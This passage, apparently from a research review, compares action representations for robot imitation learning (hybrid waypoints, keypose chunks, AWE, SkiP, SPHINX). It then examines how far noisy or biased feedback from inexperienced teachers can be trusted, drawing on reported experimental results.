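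The policies that used only waypoints almost never succeeded. Belkhale and colleagues report that they were imprecise during contact, where the exact speed of movement matters, and that the controller's straight paths did not match what people had done. However, these waypoints came from demonstrations in which the operator controlled every step. Sundaresan and colleagues later recorded demonstrations as waypoints from the start, and completed the same nut task with waypoints alone in about 87% of trials. The near-zero results show that simply cutting an ordinary demonstration into waypoints does not work, but they are weaker evidence about whether the task needs dense actions.

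Most of the figures in the table probably come from single training runs, since they are all multiples of 2%, as a test with 50 starting positions would give. A difference of a few points therefore means one or two extra failures, but the fall to 58% is far too large to explain that way.

### When the arm itself is unreliable

The researchers also added random disturbances to the simulated arm's movements in the nut task.

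| Disturbance | HYDRA | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 84% |
| Mild | 92% | 76% |
| Strong | 86% | 60% |

HYDRA lost 4 points under the strong disturbance, while the baseline lost 24. The controller keeps measuring where the arm is, so if something knocks the arm sideways, the next movement still points at the waypoint. A dense policy has to find the right action in a state that may not have been in its training data.

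This may be one reason HYDRA's lead was larger on the real arm, which does not carry out a command exactly the same way each time. The real tasks were also longer, so errors had more time to build up.

In this test, the researchers disturbed the robot but didn't change the demonstrations it learned from, so the result doesn't show whether HYDRA tolerates clumsy teachers. A policy that recovers well from a push can still learn the wrong grasp from a person who demonstrates it badly.

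### How much depends on the labels

Somebody has to provide the mode labels, and the method works only if they are reasonable. Belkhale and colleagues give three guidelines. Free-space stretches should be ones that the controller can reproduce without hitting anything. Dense phases should include all contact with objects. And the labels should follow the same plan in every demonstration. For the nut, the plan was:

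1. Move to a waypoint above the nut.
2. Go down, grasp the nut and pick it up, using dense actions.
3. Move to a waypoint higher up.
4. Move to a waypoint above the peg.
5. Fit the nut over the peg, using dense actions.

Within these guidelines, the exact labels mattered little. Belkhale and colleagues reported that the amount of extra time they included around each contact made no apparent difference. Adding one unnecessary waypoint to every free-space stretch lowered success on the nut task from 90% to 86%, and adding two lowered it to 80%. When they combined labels from two people, success was 86%.

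A network can also learn to do much of the labelling. When people labelled 90% of the demonstrations and the network labelled the rest, the resulting policy succeeded 92% of the time. When people labelled only 25%, or 50 of the 200 demonstrations, the policy succeeded 82% of the time.

These tests suggest that small differences between careful labellers matter little. But the labellers were the researchers, who knew how HYDRA would use each click, and one person did all the labelling for each task in the main experiments. A beginner might click too early, forget to click, or hold the button through half of a free-space movement. Nobody has measured how often these mistakes would happen or how much they would matter.

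Labelling during a demonstration also gives the teacher a second task while steering. Belkhale and colleagues say the button added no recording time for their operator, but acknowledge that it could add mental effort and change how people demonstrate. They suggest the change might help, because having to mark waypoints may lead people to place them more consistently. They left this question to a future user study.

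Later hybrid methods still need some labels. *HoMeR* (2025) trains on them. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) make the button more useful to the operator by having it trigger a ready-made movement.

### What this means for beginners' demonstrations

HYDRA's design gives good reason to expect that it would tolerate a beginner's wandering path through free space, but the experiments did not test this. The simulated nut demonstrations came from the proficient operator in the collection by Mandlekar and colleagues, and a proficient user also gave the demonstrations on the real arm. That collection also includes nut demonstrations from less skilled people, so the researchers could have added mode labels to those and compared the results.

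The bigger problem is that beginners also make mistakes during contact, where HYDRA copies the recorded actions as they are. Most failures in the study of teaching methods described at the start were of this kind, involving slipped grasps and misaligned tools. The controller can replace a wandering reach with a sensible one because the goal is simply to arrive. Belkhale and colleagues had no comparable rule for correcting a hesitant grasp or a crooked insertion.

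The HYDRA paper attributes the method's lower success on the toast task than on the coffee task mainly to less consistent demonstrations, especially during dense phases. Those demonstrations came from a skilled operator. A beginner's would probably be even less consistent during contact, and the hybrid representation would leave most of that inconsistency in the data.

Moving in straight lines causes a different problem. In the mug task, suppose the teacher carries the mug in a curve around the laptop and clicks only at the far end. The controller will take the mug straight over the keyboard. The teacher can prevent this by adding a click at the bend, as the researchers did when they added waypoints in the nut task to keep the nut from hitting the peg. But to do this, a beginner has to know which parts of a path the robot will keep. The robot also can't use its cameras to avoid something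 that gets in the way during the movement, because it ignores the policy until the arm arrives or five seconds have passed.

A planner that avoids collisions would remove the need for a clear straight path, but it would not keep the extra distance from the laptop that the teacher wanted unless somebody had specified it. A cautious teacher could instead mark the whole curve as a dense phase, and the robot would learn the curve from the recorded actions, including the wobbles. If the teacher held the button for the entire demonstration, HYDRA would become ordinary behavioral cloning.

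## Does predicting waypoints make a robot tolerant of noisy demonstrations?

HYDRA's designers disturbed only the robot's arm, while Ge and colleagues disturbed the demonstrations it learned from. In their simulations, a policy that predicted where each stage ends coped far better with these disturbances than a step-by-step policy, but the step-by-step policy did better on a real robot. The results depended heavily on the controller that moves the arm from the end of one stage to the next.

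### Action chunks

Most current imitation policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted from a single observation. The robot carries out part or all of the chunk before it takes a new observation and predicts the next one. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every large effort to train robot policies since 2023 has used chunks.

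Predicting actions in chunks already helps with one kind of noise, pauses. If a teacher stops for ten steps before grasping a mug, the recording contains 11 nearly identical observations, and only the last is immediately followed by movement. A policy that predicts one action at a time therefore learns mostly to stay still. If the policy carries out eight actions per chunk, eight of the 11 observations lead to movement before the chunk ends.

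Policies do copy pauses. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes trained policies that hardly move for long periods, often at the delicate points where the demonstrators had paused or made only small movements. In *MoMaGen* (2025), the researchers deleted such pauses and small movements from the demonstrations before training, because operators in simulation find depth hard to judge and often hesitate before a grasp.

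In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how far pauses and other effects of the demonstrator's memory explain the success of chunks. They trained policies that saw only the last two observations. When the demonstrations came from a program that considered only the current state, the robot generally did best by looking again after every action. Acting for longer without looking helped when the demonstrator's actions also depended on the past, as people's do. That benefit disappeared when the policy had a long enough memory.

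A chunk has one slot for each future step, and the designer chooses what the slots hold. In a dense chunk, each slot holds the target pose for that step, while in a keypose chunk it holds the pose at the end of the stage that step belongs to. For example, if the arm will reach down for 20 steps and then lift for 30, the first 20 slots of a keypose chunk hold the pose at the bottom and the next 30 hold the pose at the top.

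### A matched comparison

Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of chunk mainly on a simulated arm that stacks one cube on another. Both policies had the same demonstrations, network, amount of training and chunk length (50 slots), and both carried out eight slots, or 0.4 seconds of movement, before taking a new observation. Because a keypose can be far away, the keypose policy's controller also had a speed limit, set at the 95th percentile of the movements in the demonstrations.

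A program gave the demonstrations in six stages: approach, descend, close the gripper, lift, place and open. The researchers then disturbed its movements at three increasing levels. At the strongest level, the disturbances were:

- changes of speed, from half to twice the original,
- pauses of 3 to 10 steps, with a probability of up to 60% in each movement,
- detours of up to 8 centimetres, and
- small random movements of the joints.

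The detours and joint movements affected only the approach and the placing of the cube, not the short movements around the grasp. At the strongest level, the average demonstration took 167 steps instead of 105.

With 100 demonstrations, the dense policy's success rate within 200 steps fell from 80.2% on clean data to 47.5% at the strongest noise level. The keypose policy's success rate rose from 83.2% to 86.2%, and its lowest at any level was 78.5%. Two other networks showed the same pattern. One of them, the large pretrained vision-language-action model π0.5, reached 52.2% with dense chunks and 90.0% with keyposes at the strongest noise level.

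These keyposes came from the program's own plan, which the disturbances did not change, so the policy had perfect labels. To test whether that explained the result, the researchers also extracted keyposes from the disturbed recordings, and success was still 85.8%. However, the extraction relied on knowing the number and order of the stages and assumed that the arm moves between them in straight lines. In a separate check, more than 98% of the extracted keyposes were within 5 millimetres and 2 degrees of the program's, but a person would rarely end each stage so consistently.

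### Slow or unsuccessful?

A policy that copies slow demonstrations can run out of time on a task it would eventually complete. Ge and colleagues tested for this by letting the policies trained on the most disturbed demonstrations continue to 400 steps in 300 new scenes. They also ran the dense policy 1.5 times as fast, without retraining it.

| Policy | Success within 200 steps | Success within 400 steps |
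|---|---|---|
| Dense | 45.7% | 71.1% |
| Dense, sped up | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Keypose | 84.7% | 88.8% |

The keypose policy's lead over the ordinary dense policy shrank from 39 to 18 percentage points with the extra time, so the dense policy's slowness accounts for more than half of the original lead. The 400-step figures matter more for a household robot, since 200 extra steps take only ten seconds. Speeding up the dense policy is an easy partial remedy, although the keypose policy still led the faster version by 13 points within 400 steps.

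Standardising the recordings did not help in this test. The researchers adapted the resampling method that Yang and colleagues had used successfully on real tasks. With it, the dense policy's success at the strongest level was 46.0%, about the same as without it. But the adapted method also cut success with clean demonstrations to 24.2%, which suggests that it suited this simulator badly, so the test is weak evidence against resampling in general.

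### Clean demonstrations

With clean demonstrations, the keypose policy had an advantage only when there were few of them.

| Clean demonstrations | Dense | Keypose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| 250 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| 500 | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.4% |

The keypose policy led the dense policy by 3.9 points with 100 demonstrations but trailed it by 4.5 points with 250, and both differences were statistically detectable. With 500 and 1,000 demonstrations, the two policies were equivalent by the researchers' criterion, a difference within five points. With 100 demonstrations, the keypose policy also led by 10 to 13 points when the cubes were larger, smaller or farther out than in training.

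Disturbing the demonstrations may even have helped the keypose policy. It succeeded 96.3% of the time when trained on 250 of the most disturbed demonstrations, and 89.2% when trained on 250 clean ones. A likely reason is that the disturbed arm visited more places while the keypose labels stayed correct, much as noise in the environment had helped in the earlier experiments on data quality. But the speed limit also changed with the demonstrations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the disturbance.

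### When the controller moves differently from the teacher

A keypose specifies where the arm should end up but not how to get there. Ge and colleagues found that an unsuitable controller could make a policy fail even when its predictions were accurate.

In one simulated task, the arm had to lift a peg lying on a table and stand it upright. The dense policy succeeded 76.8% of the time and the keypose policy 1.0%. The keypose policy predicted the right poses, but its controller finished moving the gripper before it finished turning it, so the gripper came down at an angle and jammed on the peg. Making the movement and the turn finish together raised success only to 24.0%. When the researchers collected new demonstrations with a slower version of the keypose controller, the keypose policy's success rose to 86.6%, compared with 85.1% for a dense policy trained on the same data.

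Even if the arm hits nothing, the controller may take a route that no demonstration took. The policy receives a new observation every eight steps, so it then has to predict from an unfamiliar state. This is less likely with a dense policy, because its chunks follow the demonstrated movement. In a task that involved building a small pyramid from three cubes, the keypose policy scored 44.9% and the dense policy 69.4%. After the researchers revised the demonstrations and matched the controller to them, the keypose policy scored 82.1% and the dense policy 82.4%.

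The same problem appeared on a real arm that learned to open a drawer from 90 demonstrations, which people had recorded with a hand-held gripper carrying a camera. The gripper had to turn about 90 degrees to grasp the handle. The dense policy opened the drawer in 17 of 20 trials and the keypose policy in 2.

The keypose controller limits movement and turning separately. Suppose the handle is 30 centimetres away, the gripper must turn 90 degrees, and the limits are 1 centimetre and 5 degrees per step. The gripper finishes turning after 18 steps, with 12 centimetres still to go. The demonstrators had made most of the turn in the last few centimetres, so the camera on the gripper showed the robot views that were missing from the training data.

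The researchers then adjusted the controller's turning and forward speeds to match the demonstrations as closely as possible. Without retraining, the keypose policy succeeded in 11 of 20 trials. The remaining gap of six trials could be due to chance, but the researchers made the adjustment after seeing the failures, and they trained only one policy for each kind of chunk. The need for this adjustment is a serious drawback for a household robot. An engineer can tune the controller or collect new demonstrations to suit it, but a person teaching a robot at home would not know that the controller was at fault.

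The policy in *SegDiff* (2026) predicts the whole movement up to the next keypose instead of leaving it to a fixed controller. The method did especially well with few demonstrations. Predicting this movement should reduce the mismatch with the controller, but a policy that learns this movement can also learn a teacher's detours.

### Finding waypoints without labels

HYDRA needs a person to mark the waypoints, and the extraction procedure in the cube experiment needed a description of the task's stages. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, avoid both with automatic waypoint extraction, or AWE. It keeps the smallest number of recorded poses for which:

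largest distance from any recorded pose to the straight lines between waypoints ≤ η

The tolerance η is the only setting for choosing waypoints. AWE finds them as follows:

1. It draws a straight line from the first pose to the last. If every pose in between lies within η of the line, it keeps only the two ends.
2. Otherwise, it tries each pose in between as a place to split the recording, and solves the two parts in the same way.
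3. It keeps the split that gives the fewest waypoints overall.

Each observation then gets the next waypoint as its training target. Suppose a teacher moves the mug 30 centimetres to the right and then 10 centimetres down, and η is 1 centimetre. If the path wobbles by 5 millimetres, AWE still needs only the start, the corner and the end. A pause adds no waypoints because the arm doesn't move. But an 8-centimetre detour adds at least one waypoint, and the robot will reproduce most of the detour.

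AWE therefore removes irregular timing and small wobbles but keeps large detours. It also keeps a deliberate curve around the laptop, which a policy that predicts only the final pose would lose. The recorded path does not show whether the teacher intended a detour.

The results of Ge and colleagues fit this account. Under the strongest disturbances, their version of AWE lost 12 points less than dense chunks did with a limit of 200 steps, but only 2 points less with a limit of 400, and the 2-point difference could be chance. Keyposes lost 36 and 17 points less than dense chunks at the same limits. AWE seems to have helped mainly with speed, although the researchers used their own variant with a very tight tolerance and did not tune its controller separately.

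Shi and colleagues tested AWE on ordinary demonstrations from proficient people. The table shows AWE's effect on a diffusion policy that learned to fit a square nut over a peg.

| Demonstrations | Diffusion policy | With AWE |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44.3% | 62.3% |
| 50 | 57.3% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 91.7% |
| 200 | 95.0% | 94.7% |

Like keyposes, AWE helped most with few demonstrations and not at all with many. On a real two-armed robot, it raised success at making coffee from 36% to 64%, with smaller gains on two easier tasks. AWE works only with policies that can represent several possible actions, because similar demonstrations may produce different waypoints. Policies that predicted a single average action did worse with AWE than without it. Precise tasks also need a small error tolerance, which leaves more waypoints and reduces the benefit.

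### Skipping only the easy parts

*SkiP* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gets hybrid behaviour from a single network by changing only its training targets. It divides each demonstration into key segments, such as grasping and aligning, and skip segments, such as reaching through free space. The target is the next action as usual in key segments, but in skip segments it is the first action of the next key segment. In one example, the robot jumps from the beginning of a reach to step 66, just before it grasps a cup.

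The division is automatic. For each moment, the method takes the changes in the action over a short window, splits them into slow and fast components, and calculates:

r = energy in the fast components / total energy

SkiP marks roughly the quarter of the recording with the highest r as key, then adds stretches where the path bends sharply, gripper movements and moments when the arm stops. On ten simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, SkiP succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 71% for ACT, a standard policy that outputs dense chunks of actions. SkiP needed 73 steps per attempt, while ACT needed 139. A version that predicted only keyframes succeeded 49% of the time.

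The researchers then adapted π0.5 to three real tasks, with 15 trials of each.

| Task | Dense | Keyframes only | SkiP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 40.0% | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| Stacking bowls | 33.3% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Tidying a desk | 66.7% | 13.3% | 73.3% |

Over the 45 trials, the dense policy succeeded 21 times, SkiP 26 times and the keyframe-only policy 4 times. SkiP's lead over the dense policy could be luck, but using keyframes alone clearly failed.

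SkiP is sensitive to where the key segments fall. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, chose them on the ten simulated tasks, success fell from 85% to 30%. Placing them at regular intervals gave 52%. This is a concern with beginners' demonstrations because the automatic division relies on fast changes, bends and stops. If a beginner wobbles or hesitates in free space, the method may mark that stretch as key and teach the robot to copy it. Dai and colleagues report no test with deliberately disturbed demonstrations.

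### Switching cameras as well as actions

SPHINX, the hybrid system that Sundaresan and colleagues built after HYDRA, also changes what the robot looks at. To choose a waypoint, it uses a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the scene built from two fixed cameras. It first picks a salient point, such as the mug's handle, and then predicts where the gripper should go relative to it:

waypoint position = position of the salient point + predicted offset

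Once the arm is close, SPHINX switches to dense actions based on a wrist camera, which shows fine detail but little of the surroundings. Each part of the policy also predicts whether to continue with a waypoint or dense actions, or to stop.

How people give demonstrations matters as much here as the network. The teacher sees the point cloud in a web browser, clicks on the salient point and drags a virtual gripper to the desired pose. A controller then moves the real arm there. The teacher steers by hand only in the delicate phases, so the long reaches in the recording contain no wobbles or detours for the policy to copy. This looks promising for beginners, but the experiments measured the trained policies, not how well beginners could use the interface.

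Sundaresan and colleagues reported at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations that their system achieved 86.7% success across four real and two simulated tasks, an average lead of 41.1% over the next best method. Even with the fixed cameras in new positions, it stacked cups in nine of ten trials, while a diffusion policy failed every time. Most of the system's failures came from imprecise dense actions during grasping and manipulation.

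Predicting waypoints was not enough to produce these results. A simpler policy that predicted the pose directly, without salient points, did worse than diffusion policies at opening a real drawer and fitting the simulated nut, even though people could demonstrate both tasks entirely with waypoints. Waypoints reduce the number of decisions the robot has to make, but this helps only if it can predict each waypoint accurately.

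### Why waypoints alone sometimes fail

Policies that predict only waypoints or keyposes have produced very different results.

| Study and task | Waypoints or keyposes only | Dense actions |
|---|---|---|
| Belkhale and colleagues, square nut | 0–2% | 84% |
| Dai and colleagues, ten simulated tasks | 49% | 71% |
| Dai and colleagues, three real tasks | 9% | 47% |
| Ge and colleagues, cube stacking, most disturbed data | 86% | 48% |
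| Ge and colleagues, real drawer | 10%, then 55% after adjustment | 85% |

Some of the variation comes from differences between the tasks. In simulations by Dai and colleagues, using keyframes alone had the same 80% success rate as ACT at taking the lid off a pan, but only 4% at sweeping dirt into a dustpan, compared with 88% for ACT. Lifting a lid mostly requires reaching the right poses, whereas sweeping depends on the movement between them. Stacking cubes is more like lifting the lid, because a robot can do it by moving in straight lines between six poses.

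But the type of task cannot fully explain the difference, because waypoint-only policies almost never fitted the nut in the HYDRA experiments and usually did in the SPHINX experiments. HYDRA's operator controlled every step of the demonstrations, so the controller later moved differently from them. In SPHINX, the same kind of controller carried out the waypoints during teaching and afterwards. The peg experiment also suggests that the controller matters, because keyposes went from failing almost completely to matching dense actions once the demonstrations came from a suitable controller. However, SPHINX also used salient points to predict its waypoints, so the nut results do not show how much the controller contributed.

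The experiments also have different rules for when the robot takes a new observation and when it stops. With the controller, the policies in the HYDRA experiments kept each waypoint until the arm reached it or ran out of time, while the policy in the cube experiment could correct its target every 0.4 seconds. However, the cube experiment's main results count a trial as successful if the cubes are correctly stacked at any moment, even if the robot then spoils the stack.

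The keypose policy completed the task and then undid it in 27.6% of its successful trials, compared with 10.3% for the dense policy. When Ge and colleagues counted only trials that were still successful at the end, the dense policy succeeded in 71.2% of trials with clean demonstrations, compared with 61.1% for the keypose policy. After both policies learned when to stop, each succeeded in about 77% of trials. A keypose policy therefore needs a reliable way to stop, so that a household robot doesn't stack dishes and then knock them over.

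### Which noise each representation absorbs

The table combines these results with inferences from how each method builds its training targets. "Hybrid" means a policy like HYDRA, with correctly labelled free-space and contact phases.

| Fault in the demonstration | Dense chunks | AWE | Keyposes | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or uneven speed | Largely copied | Removed | Removed | Removed in free space |
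| Small wobble | Averaged out if there is enough data | Removed if within the tolerance | Removed | Removed in free space |
| Large detour | Copied | Copied | Removed | Removed in free space |
| Stage ends in the wrong place | Copied | Copied | Copied | Copied |
| Clumsy contact | Copied | Mostly copied | Replaced by the controller's movement, which may fail | Copied |

Keyposes remove the most noise from the path and timing, but they rely the most on the controller. Dense chunks keep more of the teacher's mistakes, along with movements that the task may need. A hybrid policy is a reasonable compromise when contact is delicate, if someone or something can mark where contact begins.

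None of the representations corrects a stage that ends in the wrong place, and this error could be especially harmful with keyposes. If a teacher stops beside the mug instead of above it, every slot for that stage has the wrong target. Ge and colleagues disturbed the demonstrations but left the planned endpoints unchanged, and they kept only demonstrations that succeeded. A more realistic test of beginners' teaching would also vary where each stage ends and include hesitant or crooked grasps.

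## How far feedback from inexperienced people can be relied on

Better questions and simpler action representations reduce the harm from a beginner's mistakes, but some mistakes always remain. The damage they do depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors tend to cancel out as feedback accumulates because they point in different directions, but when errors are systematic, more feedback only makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

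### What repetition can and cannot fix

Suppose a robot shows several people two ways of carrying the mug and asks which is less likely to spill the coffee. If each person is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A majority of five is right 94% of the time.

But people who watch the same video can make the same mistake. Suppose the camera angle hides the tilt of the mug in one question out of ten, so everyone gets that question wrong, and people are right 89% of the time on the rest. Each person is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right only 89% of the time, and adding more people can't raise this above 90%. Voting makes the answers less accurate on questions that most people get wrong. If each person is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of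 the time.

Extra answers, like extra demonstrations, can't reveal a feature that everybody overlooks. A household robot will often have just one teacher, and asking that person again helps little if they remember their first answer or repeat the same misjudgement.

A robot can detect that something is wrong when a person's answers are inconsistent, but it can't distinguish someone who makes the same mistake every time from someone with a different preference.

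### When the robot misunderstands how people choose

The exponential choice model allows for random mistakes, but not for a person who consistently errs in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that expects only random mistakes cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

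Data alone cannot show a robot how a person plans, according to a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that Shah and colleagues recount. Any reward fits any behaviour if the robot may also assume any way of planning, including one that ignores the reward and always produces what the person did. For example, the same demonstrations of keeping the mug away from the laptop could come from a competent teacher who wants to protect the laptop or a hopelessly incompetent one who wants to hit it.

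The robot therefore has to assume something about the teacher. Shah and colleagues tried two ways of learning how a teacher plans, both assuming that the teacher plans the same way across similar tasks. One starts from a model of a perfect planner and adjusts it to fit the demonstrations. The other learns from tasks where the robot is given the reward. They tested both in simulated grid worlds with 12 kinds of teacher. One teacher was unbiased, and five had biases such as giving in to small rewards nearby or underestimating the risk of slipping. The other six were the same teachers with random mistakes added.

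The table gives the reward that a robot would collect by planning with its estimate, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the robot assumes | All 12 teachers | Unbiased, no random mistakes | Unbiased, random mistakes | Tempted by nearby rewards, random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher is perfect | 67% | 87% | 9% | 53% |
| The teacher makes only random mistakes | 80% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
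| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 89% | 91% | 76% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% | 99% |

Learning how the teacher plans beat both fixed assumptions on average, but it required a neural network that plans only approximately. When the teacher was unbiased, the robot collected 98% of the reward with an exact planner and a correct assumption, compared with about 87% with the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. The learned planner also needed a sensible starting point, without which the robot collected less than 3% of the reward on average.

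The full results suggest that these particular biases did little harm by themselves. An exact planner that assumed a perfect teacher still earned 88–99% of the reward with the five biased teachers who made no random mistakes, probably because these teachers usually headed for the best square. The same planner earned only 9% with the unbiased teacher who made random mistakes. A robot should therefore always allow for some random error, even if it cannot model every bias. However, each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations generated by programs, while a person teaching a robot at home might give ten.

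*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a tiny bias in the robot's model of the teacher can cause an arbitrarily large error in the estimated reward. Under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold for real teachers, improving the model improves the estimate, even if the model is never perfect.

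Some wrong assumptions are much worse than others. A robot may be wrong about which options the person had, as in the earlier example of a teacher who cannot reach far enough to demonstrate a wide route. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and learns the opposite of what they want. The paper suggests that designers could limit the harm by deliberately erring towards safer mistakes.

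A bias can even be useful if the robot knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

A teacher may also care about something missing from the robot's list of features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes the robot's arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot learns to carry things closer to the table.

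Their remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as an attempt to change a feature the robot knows. A person who wanted the arm lower would push straight down, not mostly sideways. The robot calculates the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of joints, and ‖u‖² measures the effort of the push. For an arm with seven joints, β is 3.5 if the person used one unit more effort than necessary, and 0.1 if they used 35 units more. The robot then compares β with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, to estimate the probability that the push concerned a known feature. It updates its weights almost as usual if this probability is high and hardly changes them if it is low.

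Twelve people aged 18 to 30 tested this on a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. The researchers showed each person the motion to teach. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method kept it significantly closer to the desired motion than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001). The two methods did about equally well when the robot had the feature. Participants noticed fewer unintended changes with the new method, but did not think that the robot completed the task or understood them significantly better. Those ratings are expected, since the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it the missing feature.

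The researchers then applied the idea to demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). When 12 people demonstrated keeping a cup away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the demonstrations led to a confident and correct estimate. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every set of weights.

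Two further tests revealed weaknesses. After the researchers changed the starting position, some routes that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot already knew the laptop feature, which explained those demonstrations well, so it became confident that the laptop mattered. In the other test, people had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the robot's definition of the feature favoured lowering it all the way at once. Individual demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

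Low confidence can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the teacher is clumsy, or that the robot's definition of a feature differs from people's. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. The robot could ignore valid corrections from a beginner who pushes awkwardly. More flexible rewards don't solve the problem, because they can fit almost any single piece of feedback, including a misleading one.

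### Methods for corrupted answers

Another approach is to accept that some answers are wrong and try to limit their influence. Researchers have filtered out suspicious answers, created additional training data and redesigned the networks. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) instead changes how the answers count. It starts with a diffusion policy that can already do a task in several ways, and uses comparisons to adjust the policy directly towards the way a person prefers, without first estimating a reward.

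For each comparison, the robot calculates Δ, a score for how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred motion and away from the rejected one. If Δ is negative, the policy has moved against the answer. Standard training adds up a penalty for each comparison:

penalty = −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

A wrong answer can dominate this sum, because the penalty has no upper limit. If the policy disagrees with an answer so strongly that Δ is −10, the penalty is about 10. RoDiF treats σ(Δ) as a vote between 0 and 1, so one answer can never cost more than one vote. With N comparisons, its loss is approximately:

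loss = −log σ(total votes − (1 − γ) × N)

The number γ is an estimated upper limit on the share of wrong answers. With 100 comparisons and γ = 0.3, the policy needs to match about 70 answers. Vatsa and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with all-or-nothing votes, the right policy always meets this threshold if γ is at least as high as the true error rate.

The proof makes no assumption about which answers are wrong, but it does not guarantee that only the right policy will pass. Suppose 30 of the 100 comparisons depend on the mug's distance from the laptop, and the teacher gets all 30 wrong. The right policy agrees with the other 70 answers and passes. A policy that brings the mug too close to the laptop can agree with all 100, so it passes too.

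Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated tasks. They generated the "human" answers by rule instead of asking people to judge pairs of motions. For each task, they chose a preferred way to do it, such as passing an obstacle on the left, and paired every motion of that kind with every motion of another kind. They then reversed a randomly chosen 0%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers. The table shows how often the policy used the preferred way at the three lower error rates.

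| Task | Before training | No wrong answers | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

RoDiF and standard training did about equally well when every answer was correct, and RoDiF's advantage grew as errors increased. However, another existing method, CPO, also tolerated errors on the obstacle task. It steered the policy less well than RoDiF but scored 69–71% at every error rate in the table. A policy can also follow the preferred way without completing the task. After training with 30% wrong answers, the policy aligned the box only 8% of the time.

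Random reversals are probably easier to handle than real mistakes. Each motion appears in many pairs, so if the researchers reverse one pair, the others still show whether the motion was good. But a person who misjudges a motion is likely to get most of its pairs wrong. The researchers also set γ to suit the true error rate on two of the tasks, which nobody could do in a home. On the other three they used 0.45, which is more realistic. RoDiF is promising for handling occasional slips, but these experiments do not show that it can handle mistakes a beginner makes repeatedly.

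### Why robots also need to see bad behaviour

Even correct feedback can be inadequate if the robot encounters few failures. Some robots now use a general-purpose reward model, a network that scores from video how well the robot followed a written instruction. This could spare the teacher from judging every attempt. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that these models score attempts too highly because researchers train them mostly on successes.

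Researchers tested three models on recordings of real robots that people had scored. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the model and the person scored the same attempt higher. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The models matched people's choices 72–77% of the time when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52–62% of the time when it used tools. In one video, the robot had to put down a lid without touching a bowl. It knocked the bowl, but all three models still gave the attempt high scores.

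Tian and colleagues then gave one of the models examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, but not on difficult ones. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10%, even for pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks the model then scored, so a household robot would probably need examples of failures at its own chores to gain as much.

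These results mean that a beginner's failed attempts can be useful. A recording in which the arm drops the mug is a poor example for a policy that copies actions, but it can help train a model to recognise a dropped mug. Many filters discard such recordings and lose that information. Someone still has to label them correctly, but most people can tell that a mug has fallen without knowing how to operate the arm.

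The most useful failures can also be the most harmful. Nobody wants a robot to spill coffee on a laptop or swing a knife towards a person just to collect training data. Tian and colleagues mainly ask researchers and companies to stop discarding data from failures that already happen during testing and normal use, although they consider deliberate failures plausible in controlled settings. This would provide data on many minor accidents but few of the rare, serious ones that matter most for safety.

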